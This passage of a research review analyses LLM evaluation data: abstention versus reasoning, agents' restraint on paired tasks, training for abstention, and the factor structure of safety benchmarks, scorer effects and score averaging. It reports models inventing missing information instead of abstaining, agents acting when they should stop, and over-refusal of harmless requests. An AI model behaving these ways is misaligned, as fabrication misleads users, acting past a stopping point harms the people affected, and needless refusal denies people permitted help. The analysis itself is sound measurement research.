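Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. For s1.1, raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) increased accuracy and either reduced abstention or left it unchanged. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but the model still gave a definite answer, sometimes after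 inventing the missing information.

These results come from only two pairs, so the size of the drop may not apply to other models. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. Tülu 3 provides some further support. Its developers released a version after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and exact compliance with instructions. An automatic judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

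### One kind of abstention or several?

Abstention itself may depend on what kind of information is missing. In the summer of 2026, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions of four kinds:

- questions about people, places and works that do not exist;
- questions about events after a model's training;
- questions about very obscure facts;
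- questions about a value that the researchers had blacked out in a document.

Each model's score for a kind of question combined how often it abstained or hedged, how often it avoided an outright false answer, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy when it answered. Scores for the first three kinds correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.95, but their correlations with scores for the document questions ranged from −0.21 to 0.02. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on questions about nonexistent things and first on document questions, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on nonexistent things and eleventh on documents.

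So a model that abstains when it doesn't have the answer in memory may not abstain when a document doesn't contain the answer. But the intervals are wide, and the models did well and differed least on the document questions, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The evidence justifies testing the two separately but doesn't establish how strongly they are related.

Across the 14 models, the share of questions on which a model abstained or hedged correlated with its calibration at 0.33. The 95% interval, −0.20 to 0.67, is consistent with anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28% of questions but had the second-best calibration, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 86% and ranked in the middle for calibration.

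Some of the differences come from the program that classified the responses. In a sample of 560 responses, it understated the rate of abstaining and hedging by 14 percentage points compared with human labels, and the error was about 12 points smaller for Claude models than for the others. The same four Claude models ranked highest overall with either the program's labels or the human ones, though in a different order.

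Şenol and colleagues did not test reasoning, and they excluded responses that used hidden reasoning. To check whether weak models were just bad at reading, they restored the blacked-out values, and the models then answered correctly 99.2% of the time. That rules out poor reading as the explanation, but a test that nearly every model passes cannot show how abstention relates to ability.

### Is an agent's restraint independent of its skill?

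An agent that acts when it should stop can do more damage than a chatbot that guesses. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with tools on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version, while the other has one detail changed so that the agent should stop or ask a question. For example, a file's own records might date it to 2024 while the official register gives 2025. An agent that always acted or always stopped would score zero on pairs.

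The 17 models passed 80.6% of the versions where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both versions of 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was practically level at 59.4%, but got there differently:

| Model | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should abstain | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
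| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that abstention is largely independent of the general ability to solve tasks. Within each model, the correlation between passing the act version of a pair and passing the abstain version averaged −0.10. Across 136 points, one for each model in each of eight scenarios, the correlation was −0.25 (p < 0.01).

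Neither statistic directly compares more capable models with less capable ones. The within-model figure describes which tasks go together. The 136 points mix differences between models with differences between scenarios, and some scenarios make it easy to act and hard to notice a reason to stop. In the scenario where an agent should notice conflicting instructions, for example, the models passed 90% of the act versions and 41% of the abstain versions. Such scenarios can produce a negative correlation even if better models are better at both acting and abstaining. The p-value is also too low if it was calculated as though the eight points from each model were independent.

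The published scores allow a more direct check. For each model and scenario, Liu and colleagues report how often the model passed both versions of a pair, and how often it passed the abstain version when it had passed the act version (the conditional abstention rate). Dividing the first figure by the second gives the model's success rate when it should act. Averaged over the scenarios, this success rate correlates with the conditional abstention rate at about −0.25 across the 17 models, which matches the earlier value by coincidence. The 95% interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.26, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely. This supports the researchers' conclusion better than their own statistics do.

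Still, the act score is an imperfect measure of ability because it mainly records whether an agent went ahead when it should. An agent that acts readily will do well on act versions and badly on abstain versions, which could hide a positive link between ability and good judgment. Signal detection theory can roughly separate willingness to act from judgment if a pass on an act version and a failure on an abstain version both count as decisions to act. On that basis, d′ is about 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, although Flash had the slightly higher act score. Pro, the more capable model, seems to be better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

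Newer models have changed in different directions. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models gained 13 and 22 points, respectively, on the abstain versions, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Open-weight models did as well as closed ones when they should act (81% versus 80%) but abstained correctly less often (53% versus 62%). Developers' choices probably matter a good deal to these differences.

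### Training one behaviour at a time

Compute, noise and the choice of models all affect correlations across models. Training experiments avoid these problems by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. If researchers can raise abstention while knowledge and reasoning stay the same, the three scores measure more than one trait.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) provides a fairly clean case with agents that search for answers. When 10% of the training examples were abstentions, the agent withheld 10.9% of its answers. Of the answers it still gave, 59% were right, up from 53% before, and its accuracy over all questions fell by only half a point. If the training changed nothing else, only about 5% of the withheld answers would have been right. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered accuracy by almost 6 points.

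Doubling the share of abstention examples did not work as well. The agent withheld another 2.2% of its answers and lost another 1.3 points of accuracy, so about 59% of the extra withheld answers would have been right. That is no better than withholding answers at random, though differences this small could be noise between training runs. Rewarding abstention directly was worse still, since even a reward of 0.05 led an agent trained from scratch to abstain 99.9% of the time.

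Accuracy can also rise without any abstention. *REIN* (2026) trained two models to reflect on their answers, which raised their average accuracy across four benchmarks. The models still answered every question, and began to abstain only after the researchers added a reward for saying "I don't know" to questions beyond the models' ability.

Reasoning and abstention are not completely separate during training, because better reasoning changes how often abstaining is the better choice. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on school mathematics problems, with a penalty of λ for each wrong answer. When λ was 3, answering scored better on average than abstaining only if the model was right more than 75% of the time. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed that level within 40 training steps, so it kept answering. With a penalty slightly above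 a critical value, it learned to abstain on 11% of the problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest. At four times the critical value, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

This may help explain why reasoning training reduced abstention in the study by Kirichenko and colleagues. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue about benchmarks. Even when training penalizes errors, a model that improves quickly can become accurate enough to score better on average by answering than by abstaining before it has learned to abstain.

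The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes the largest experiment, which used Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. The developers first showed Beam examples of abstention based on which questions it could and could not answer. They then used reinforcement learning that awarded 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions Beam could already answer stayed roughly stable. The developers say the training changed when Beam answered and did not teach it new facts.

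Training also weakened the effect of longer reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the questions on which it abstained at low effort. After training, it did so for 12%. As with the hallucination rate, the two percentages cover different questions, because training changed which questions Beam abstained on. But the result suggests that reasoning does not inevitably cause the drop reported by Kirichenko and colleagues.

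The cause of the change is less clear in Beam than in the smaller experiments, because abstention tasks made up only about 3% of this stage of reinforcement learning and other training could have contributed. The cause is even less clear for *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-focused models whose developers report "far fewer hallucinations" than in open models of similar size. They retrained existing models on new text and then applied three further kinds of training. A comparison with other companies' models cannot isolate the effect of any one of these changes.

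### How far the training evidence goes

An intervention can make a model abstain more often without improving its judgment about when to abstain. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in models' internal activations that controls abstention. Pushing activations along this direction raised abstention to 88–98% on three sets of questions where abstaining was appropriate. It also raised abstention from 8–14% to 64–90% on friendly conversation openers, where abstaining was inappropriate. One model answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying there was no earlier conversation. The researchers suggest that the direction controls a broader tendency to withhold responses.

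*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked twelve leading models about unpredictable events, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. It also included matched questions that the models should answer because the data provided was sufficient, and they never declined one (0 of 864). On the unpredictable questions, some models always gave a forecast and others never did. Models gave forecasts 54% of the time when the prompt contained professional-looking market data, compared with 6.5% without data. The 54% figure overstates the problem because it includes forecasts close to 50%. Only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%.

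Aggarwal then trained a model with three billion parameters on 540 artificial examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model stopped making forecasts on the original share-price questions but still answered questions it could answer, and the effect carried over to three other subjects. However, the new behaviour depended on room to reason before answering. It failed when the required format left no such room, and in that case one version trained on a modified set of examples gave forecasts on all 48 unpredictable questions. For s1.1, by contrast, longer reasoning made abstention less likely.

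Being able to control reasoning and abstention separately in one model does not show how the two traits vary across models. If the companies with the best reasoning models also put the most work into abstention, the traits will correlate strongly among the models people can buy. The experiments show that this correlation may not hold if companies change their priorities.

### Three pairs of traits

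The studies so far compare the traits in pairs, on different models, and two of these comparisons say little about the third. If reasoning correlates at r₁ with knowledge and at r₂ with abstention, the correlation between knowledge and abstention can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If r₁ is 0.68, the value that model size alone would produce in Li's data, and r₂ is −0.25, the value from the agent tasks, then knowledge and abstention could correlate anywhere from about −0.88 to 0.54. Even this range depends on treating both inputs as exact and using success at acting as a stand-in for reasoning.

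A joint test like the one described earlier would estimate all three correlations from the same models. Artificial Analysis already runs many models on both AA-Omniscience and reasoning benchmarks, so much of the data should exist. The company would also have to rerun the AA-Omniscience questions and require the models to answer every one.

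## The traits behind safety benchmarks

Refusal is a fourth kind of behaviour, alongside factuality, abstention and reasoning. Many safety benchmarks score a model on how often it refuses harmful requests. Others score it on answering harmless requests that look dangerous, avoiding stereotypes or rejecting popular misconceptions. Evaluators usually group these under "safety". Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested whether one trait could explain the scores, and they found different numbers of traits.

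### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, covers the widest range of safety tests. They tested 192 models and looked for traits in the 134 that had a valid score on every item. They fitted the two-parameter IRT formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight trait levels, and then ran a factor analysis on those levels. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three, the number they chose, explained 77%.

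| Factor | Benchmark | What earns credit | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Judge model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests | Judge model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | True answers | Similarity to reference answers |
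| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | String matching |

Truthfulness and refusal strictness correlated at 0.01, so knowing a model's strictness would not help predict its truthfulness. Contextual harm and refusal strictness correlated at 0.65. By the formula for reversed pairs, about a quarter of model pairs would still rank in opposite orders on those two traits.

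Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are −0.67 and −0.77. This pattern is consistent with one trait that raises some scores and lowers others, because a stricter model refuses more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

Strictness therefore resembles the threshold in signal detection theory, and a strict model isn't necessarily good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. If strictness is all that links these three benchmarks, their correlations imply that it accounts for

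(0.67 × 0.77) / 0.89 ≈ 58%

of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard. The other 42% leaves room for models to differ in how well they distinguish the two kinds of request, although noise and the quirks of the benchmark must account for some of it.

### Two traits or three?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider the evidence for at least two traits robust, but they are less certain of a third because their criteria gave conflicting results. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.88 with two factors, below the conventional cutoff of 0.95, and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis kept three factors when it used only the shared variance and two when it used ordinary eigenvalues. RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, was 0.32 with one factor and did not reach the cutoff for good fit with any number of factors tested.

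As a check, they fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the passes and fails on 5,055 items, then used it to predict the responses of models they had left out. The losses in this table are their published totals divided by the number of responses. BIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better.

| Traits | Held-out loss per response | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 582,104 |
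| 2 | 0.394 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 573,025 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 582,976 |

Adding a second trait improves the predictions about twice as much as adding a third, and adding a third improves them about three times as much as adding a fourth. The model with two traits has the best BIC. With so many responses, these gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual outcome rises from 66% with one trait to 67% with two and 68% with three.

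The sample of 134 models is also less varied than it may seem. Of the 192 models in the original collection, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 19 come from Mistral. The researchers held out individual models rather than whole families, so an extra trait could have improved the predictions partly by capturing similarities between related models.

Two of the three factors rest on only two benchmarks each. With so few, an analyst can't easily distinguish a factor from a correlation between the two benchmarks' residuals, like the one between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA in the capability studies. Adding a third benchmark of the same kind, written and scored by other people, would test either factor much better than adding more models.

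### Is the second factor really truthfulness?

The truthfulness factor differs from factuality as AA-Omniscience measures it. Only one of the factor's two benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether answers are true. The other, Do-Not-Answer, consists of requests that a model should refuse. Scores on the two correlate at 0.52, and the reason isn't obvious.

TruthfulQA results are also unstable. When the researchers ran the same models again on selected items, a median of 25% of TruthfulQA results changed between pass and fail, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. The scorer is probably part of the reason. It is a program that rates how similar an answer is to reference answers, so a small change in wording can move an answer across the pass mark.

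This matters less for total scores than for single items. If an item has a chance *p* of a pass, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A disagreement rate of 25% therefore means an average variance of 0.125 per item, and over 817 items the standard error of the total is

√(0.125 / 817) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 percentage points, if the errors are independent. Random errors of this kind weaken correlations and could hardly have produced one of 0.52. But they make short tests of truthfulness less precise. A random test of 25 items ranked models on refusal strictness almost as the full set did (a correlation of 0.90), while for truthfulness the correlation was only 0.67. Choosing the most informative items raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.83.

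Interpreting the factor is a bigger problem than noise. Perhaps some models habitually answer with warnings and caveats, which could make their answers resemble TruthfulQA's references and also earn credit on Do-Not-Answer. The factor would then reflect a cautious style more than knowledge of the truth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors based on which benchmarks grouped together, so the name "truthfulness" is not evidence against this reading.

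Although truthfulness and strictness are almost uncorrelated, scores on AHB, which belongs to the refusal factor, correlate at −0.56 with scores on TruthfulQA. If each benchmark depended only on its own factor, the correlation could not exceed 0.01 in either direction. At least one benchmark must therefore depend on both factors, or some other influence must affect both benchmarks. More capable models might do better on TruthfulQA and also understand AHB's disguised requests well enough to comply with them, but the study included no capability benchmarks to test this.

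Even without this complication, the estimate of 0.01 is imprecise. With 134 independent models, the margin of error around a zero correlation between two scores is ±0.17. If similarities within model families reduce the effective sample to about 35, the margin is roughly ±0.35, and it is wider still for a correlation between factors. The data are good evidence that strictness and this second factor differ, but they don't establish that they are unrelated.

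### Traits of models or habits of scorers?

The three factors correspond to three kinds of scorer. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use a language model as the judge. Both benchmarks on the contextual-harm factor use string matching, which checks a response for set phrases. The two on the truthfulness factor use smaller specialised programs. AdvBench's requests are more like HarmBench's than Health-ORSC's medical ones, but AdvBench shares a factor with Health-ORSC, which also uses string matching. That factor may therefore reflect the scoring method rather than a trait of the models.

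*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that the choice of scorer can greatly change a benchmark's results. The study tested 13 open models on a separate set of five benchmarks based on major AI companies' usage policies, and applied every benchmark's scorer to the same responses from all five sets of prompts. On prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of responses unsafe, while JailbreakBench's labeled 12% of the same responses unsafe.

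When the scorer changed, a model's unsafe rate varied with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the scorer mattered more for just 8 of the 13 models. A scorer that is equally harsh on every model would leave correlations, and therefore factors, unchanged, so changes in rank are more relevant. If we leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguished between models, Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination of prompts and scorer, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine places out of 13.

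Khan and Hadfield-Menell also treated kinds of harm as traits and benchmarks as methods, as in the multitrait-multimethod design described earlier. If the benchmarks measure distinct kinds of harm, two benchmarks' rankings of models on fraud should agree more than one benchmark's rankings on fraud and on privacy. This was true for only four of ten categories. The benchmarks agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy, political campaigning or hate. The result for any one category is tentative because the analysis included only 13 models.

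*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a much broader comparison of 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. It analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after removing those with formatting problems or little variation. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (multiple choice, text checked against a key, or text graded by a judge model) predicted a correlation between two benchmarks about twice as well as sharing a concept. When the paper grouped formats only by whether a judge model graded the answers, sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

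Format and subject overlap a good deal in such collections because judge models score most free-text refusal tests, so the regression cannot fully separate the two. Still, one multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-text refusal tests, as expected if format itself matters.

This doesn't prove that the three factors are artefacts of scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could check by using a judge model to score the AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses they already have. If AdvBench then loaded on the refusal factor, the case for a separate trait of contextual harm would largely disappear.

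### Safety scores that follow reasoning

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks overlap with capability by extracting a general capability score from ordinary benchmarks and checking how closely safety scores followed it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of that work, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score across dozens of open models. A developer could therefore appear to make progress on safety just by training a larger model.

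*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, examines the overlap question by question. It fits multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. The analysis used no information about which group each question belonged to, and it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, so they are not an accident of one fitting run, but they may depend on these particular models and benchmarks.

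Ai2's published table gives HarmBench a correlation of −0.90 with the safety dimension, while the accompanying text describes high scores on such benchmarks as a sign of safety. The signs in that column appear to be reversed. The direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary, so flipping all of them changes nothing else. With the safety column flipped, some of the correlations are:

| Benchmark | With general reasoning | With safety |
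|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly disguised harmful requests) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

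Scores on two supposed safety benchmarks, BBQ and WMDP, clearly correlate with reasoning ability. In BBQ, for example, a model may have to say which of two people is strong when the text mentions only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could get this wrong because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

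WMDP has the opposite sign because it tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and the safety score counts right answers against the model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) scores WMDP's biology questions the same way. A model that learns more biology therefore scores as less safe, even if its willingness to help an attacker stays the same. This may be a sensible way to measure risk, since a model's knowledge matters to an attacker, but it is a poor way to measure the model's inclination to refuse.

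The BBQ result is now fairly secure. Burnell and colleagues had already found in 2023 that BBQ loaded on their reasoning factor. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also tests a kind of abstention, because "not answerable" is the right response to its ambiguous questions. Perhaps abstention depends heavily on reasoning when the evidence is in the text and the model is offered the option to abstain. But BBQ's accuracy score also covers unambiguous questions, so it isn't enough to establish this.

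Format could again explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. BBQ and WMDP are multiple-choice tests, as are several of the reasoning benchmarks, while the benchmarks that follow the safety dimension most closely require written responses. However, Ai2 found that results on the 250 harmless prompts among WildJailbreak's 2,250 items followed general reasoning more than safety, although these prompts also require written responses. In HarmBench, results on requests for copyrighted text followed the safety dimension much less closely than results on the other requests.

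Ai2 also reports that its method correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The nine-point gain is weak evidence for a second trait, because a one-trait IRT formula would probably also beat the simpler method, which ignores the difficulty of individual questions. The plain average score was slightly better than Ai2's method at ranking models on random held-out questions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could show a different pattern.

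### Several traits inside HarmBench

A factor analysis of whole benchmarks gives each benchmark a single trait level, so it misses any divisions within them. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for such divisions in results from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. The leaderboard includes four sets of harmful requests, but models passed 92–94% of the items in three of them, which leaves too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%. A response passed only if two judge models both gave it the top mark.

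The response matrix covers 81 language models and 398 items. In the 199 standard items, the user makes a harmful request directly. The 99 contextual items place such a request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items ask for protected text, such as song lyrics. The table compares several statistical models by their loss on held-out responses, so lower figures are better.

| Statistical model | Traits | Held-out loss |
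|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter formula | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch (equal discriminations) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter formula with a floor | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter formula, unnamed traits | 2 | 0.287 |
| Standard, contextual and copyright traits | 3 | 0.258 |
| One trait for each of seven kinds of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The floor, *c*, is a minimum chance of passing, however low the model's trait level:

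P(pass) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

In an ordinary exam, a floor allows for lucky guesses. In HarmBench, it could allow for lenient judges, a possibility that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also raise. HarmBench was the only one of their eight benchmarks where a floor improved the fit by their main criterion.

A single trait with a floor closes 0.148 (70%) of the 0.212 gap between 0.470 and 0.258, so comparing only those two figures would greatly overstate the evidence for extra traits. The Rasch formula does nearly as well without a floor and with fewer parameters.

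The Rasch result also suggests that something went wrong with the two-parameter fit. Rasch is a special case of the two-parameter formula, so the more flexible formula should fit the training responses at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it did much worse, with an average loss of about 0.47, against 0.31 for Rasch. Such failures are more likely when the sample includes few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution more generally that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which psychometricians developed standard IRT.

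One trait seems to be too few for HarmBench. In the fairer comparison, three named traits still predict better than one, with a loss of 0.258 instead of 0.322. They had the lower loss in all five random splits of the data, and the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from 72% to 77%. When both models use the Rasch formula, the improvement is almost the same, from 0.330 to 0.263.

Most of the improvement appears to come from the copyright items. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, the fit with one trait had a loss of 0.293, and the fit with separate traits for standard and contextual requests had a loss of 0.278. The second trait reduced the loss in every split, but only slightly. The estimated correlations are consistent with this: the standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlates at only 0.603 with the contextual trait and 0.451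 with the standard trait. By the formula for reversed pairs, about 21% of model pairs would change order between the standard and contextual traits, and 35% between the standard and copyright traits.

It makes sense that copyright stands apart, because a model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it memorised them in training. A model that did not memorise them can pass without refusing, whereas most models can write a phishing email unless they refuse. Ai2's finding about copyright came from a different collection of models, which makes it less likely that the split is peculiar to the leaderboard's data.

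### Differences between developers

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which here means that equally strict models from different developers pass the same item at different rates. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. The average pass rates were close, at 86.6% and 88.9%, but individual items can still show DIF when the averages are similar.

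They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. To set a threshold for flagging items, they simulated 5,000 response matrices with no developer effect and recorded the largest difference in each. They flagged an item only if its difference was above the 95th percentile of those largest differences. When they matched models on a single overall trait, they flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched models on the trait for each type of item, only one flag remained. A second method, based on regression, flagged 17 items with the single trait and two with the separate traits.

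Matching models on a narrower trait can remove flags. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of standard and copyright items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Developer A's models have a level of 0.5 on the standard trait and −0.5 on the copyright trait, and developer B's models have the reverse. Their overall levels are equal, but A's models pass 38% of the copyright items and B's pass 62%, so an analyst who matches on the overall level may flag those items. If the analyst instead matches on the copyright trait, they compare models that are equally good at copyright items, and the gap disappears.

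In this example, the real difference between A and B remains, but it is now a difference in trait levels, so matching on those levels hides it. Stewart and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, since they estimated the narrower traits from the same items they were testing. The fall from 13 flags to one therefore fits the idea that the single score mixes several behaviours, but it is not evidence that the two developers' models behave alike.

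Some smaller differences probably remain. A more lenient cutoff should flag about 5% of items by chance, but it flagged 94 items (24%) with matching on one trait and 50 (13%) with matching by type. Some flags may be false, because models from one company share training methods and data, so the 32 models provide less independent evidence than the simulation assumes.

When the researchers divided the items by seven kinds of harm, cybercrime still had two flagged items, or four with the regression method. OpenAI and Anthropic models may treat particular requests about hacking differently even when equally strict about cybercrime overall. By contrast, comparing closed models with open-weight ones flagged no items under the strict cutoff, although closed models passed 78% of items on average and open ones 51%. Models can therefore differ greatly in average safety scores without detectable DIF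 on any item.

### Why the studies count different numbers of traits

| Study | Models | Tests | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight safety benchmarks | At least two, perhaps three |
| Ai2 | 100 | Ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks | Two |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | HarmBench | More than one, with three named traits predicting well |

The number of traits each team found mostly reflects which benchmarks it included. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had no reasoning benchmarks, so they could not find a reasoning trait. Ai2 had six reasoning benchmarks but did not use TruthfulQA, which defines the truthfulness factor. Stewart and colleagues had only one benchmark, so they could find divisions within refusal but could not separate refusal from reasoning or truthfulness.

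In both of the larger studies, HarmBench as a whole groups with other tests of refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 of its items, close to the 298 in the HELM data that do not concern copyright, so they probably left out the copyright items, which differ most from the rest of HarmBench. The remaining difference between standard and contextual requests is too small to matter much when comparing whole benchmarks.

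The findings on over-refusal are harder to reconcile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues place it at the opposite end of refusal strictness, but Desai and colleagues conclude that refusal and over-refusal need separate traits. They tested whether held-out responses were predicted better by one shared trait or by a separate trait for each benchmark. Separate traits raised the AUC by 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark, more than for any other combination of concepts. The gain was 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks.

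However, their shared trait could only raise the chance of passing, so it could not raise one score and lower the other, as strictness does. They reversed the scores for some negatively related pairs, such as privacy and capability, but do not report doing this for refusal and over-refusal. A single strictness trait could therefore produce much of the 0.062 gain. Repeating the comparison with the over-refusal scores reversed would show how much of the gain might come from a second trait, such as skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

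Ai2's results suggest that such a skill exists and is related to reasoning. Its analysis linked performance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts to general reasoning, a link that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not have detected. OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test they used, may also contain more borderline prompts, on which a model's strictness matters more than its understanding.

Truthfulness could be a third trait alongside refusal and reasoning, or it could merge with reasoning once the same models are tested on both. The earlier capability studies disagreed on which factor TruthfulQA belongs to. Adding a few reasoning benchmarks to the eight safety benchmarks, along with a second truthfulness test that uses a different scorer, would provide much of the evidence needed to decide between these possibilities.

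## What an averaged safety score can support

Safety benchmarks measure at least two traits, and stricter refusal raises some scores while lowering others. Leaderboards often average the scores anyway and present the result as a model's safety. An unweighted average counts near-duplicate benchmarks twice and lets a gain on one benchmark offset a loss on an opposed one. Benchmarks that nearly every model passes add almost no information to the average.

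### Near-duplicate benchmarks

If *k* benchmarks measure one trait and a single benchmark measures another, an equally weighted average gives the first trait *k*/(*k* + 1) of the weight. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used give credit for refusing harmful requests, and one gives credit for answering harmless ones. A plain average of the eight therefore puts 62.5% of the weight on refusing and 12.5% on answering. A program that refused every request would score at least 62.5 out of 100. These weights can arise without anyone choosing them, because they depend on how many benchmarks researchers happened to publish on each subject.

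The same thing happens with capability scores. In *BenchScope* (2026), Sha and Zhao examined 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. They also drew 10,000 sets of random benchmark weights, and the leader changed in 38% of them. Many of those weights were lopsided, but the leader still changed 12% of the time when the weights were close to equal. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

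One remedy is to make similar benchmarks share their weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) does this by comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks, so that two with identical descriptions and no other close matches count as half a benchmark each. Adding copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of 148 moved models by an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting and 0.63 places under this method. The method was no better than equal weighting at predicting how models ranked on held-out benchmarks, so its advantage is stability. Similar descriptions can also mislead, because two tests on the same subject may measure different traits.

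Duplicate tests are useful because two tests of one trait give a more precise score than one. An evaluator can keep that precision by averaging the test scores for each trait before combining the traits into an overall score.

### Opposed benchmarks

Suppose a developer makes a model refuse more readily. Its scores rise by 20 points on each of two benchmarks of harmful requests and fall by 25 points on one of over-refusal:

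| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark 2 | 60% | 80% |
| Harmless requests answered | 90% | 65% |
| Average | 70% | 75% |

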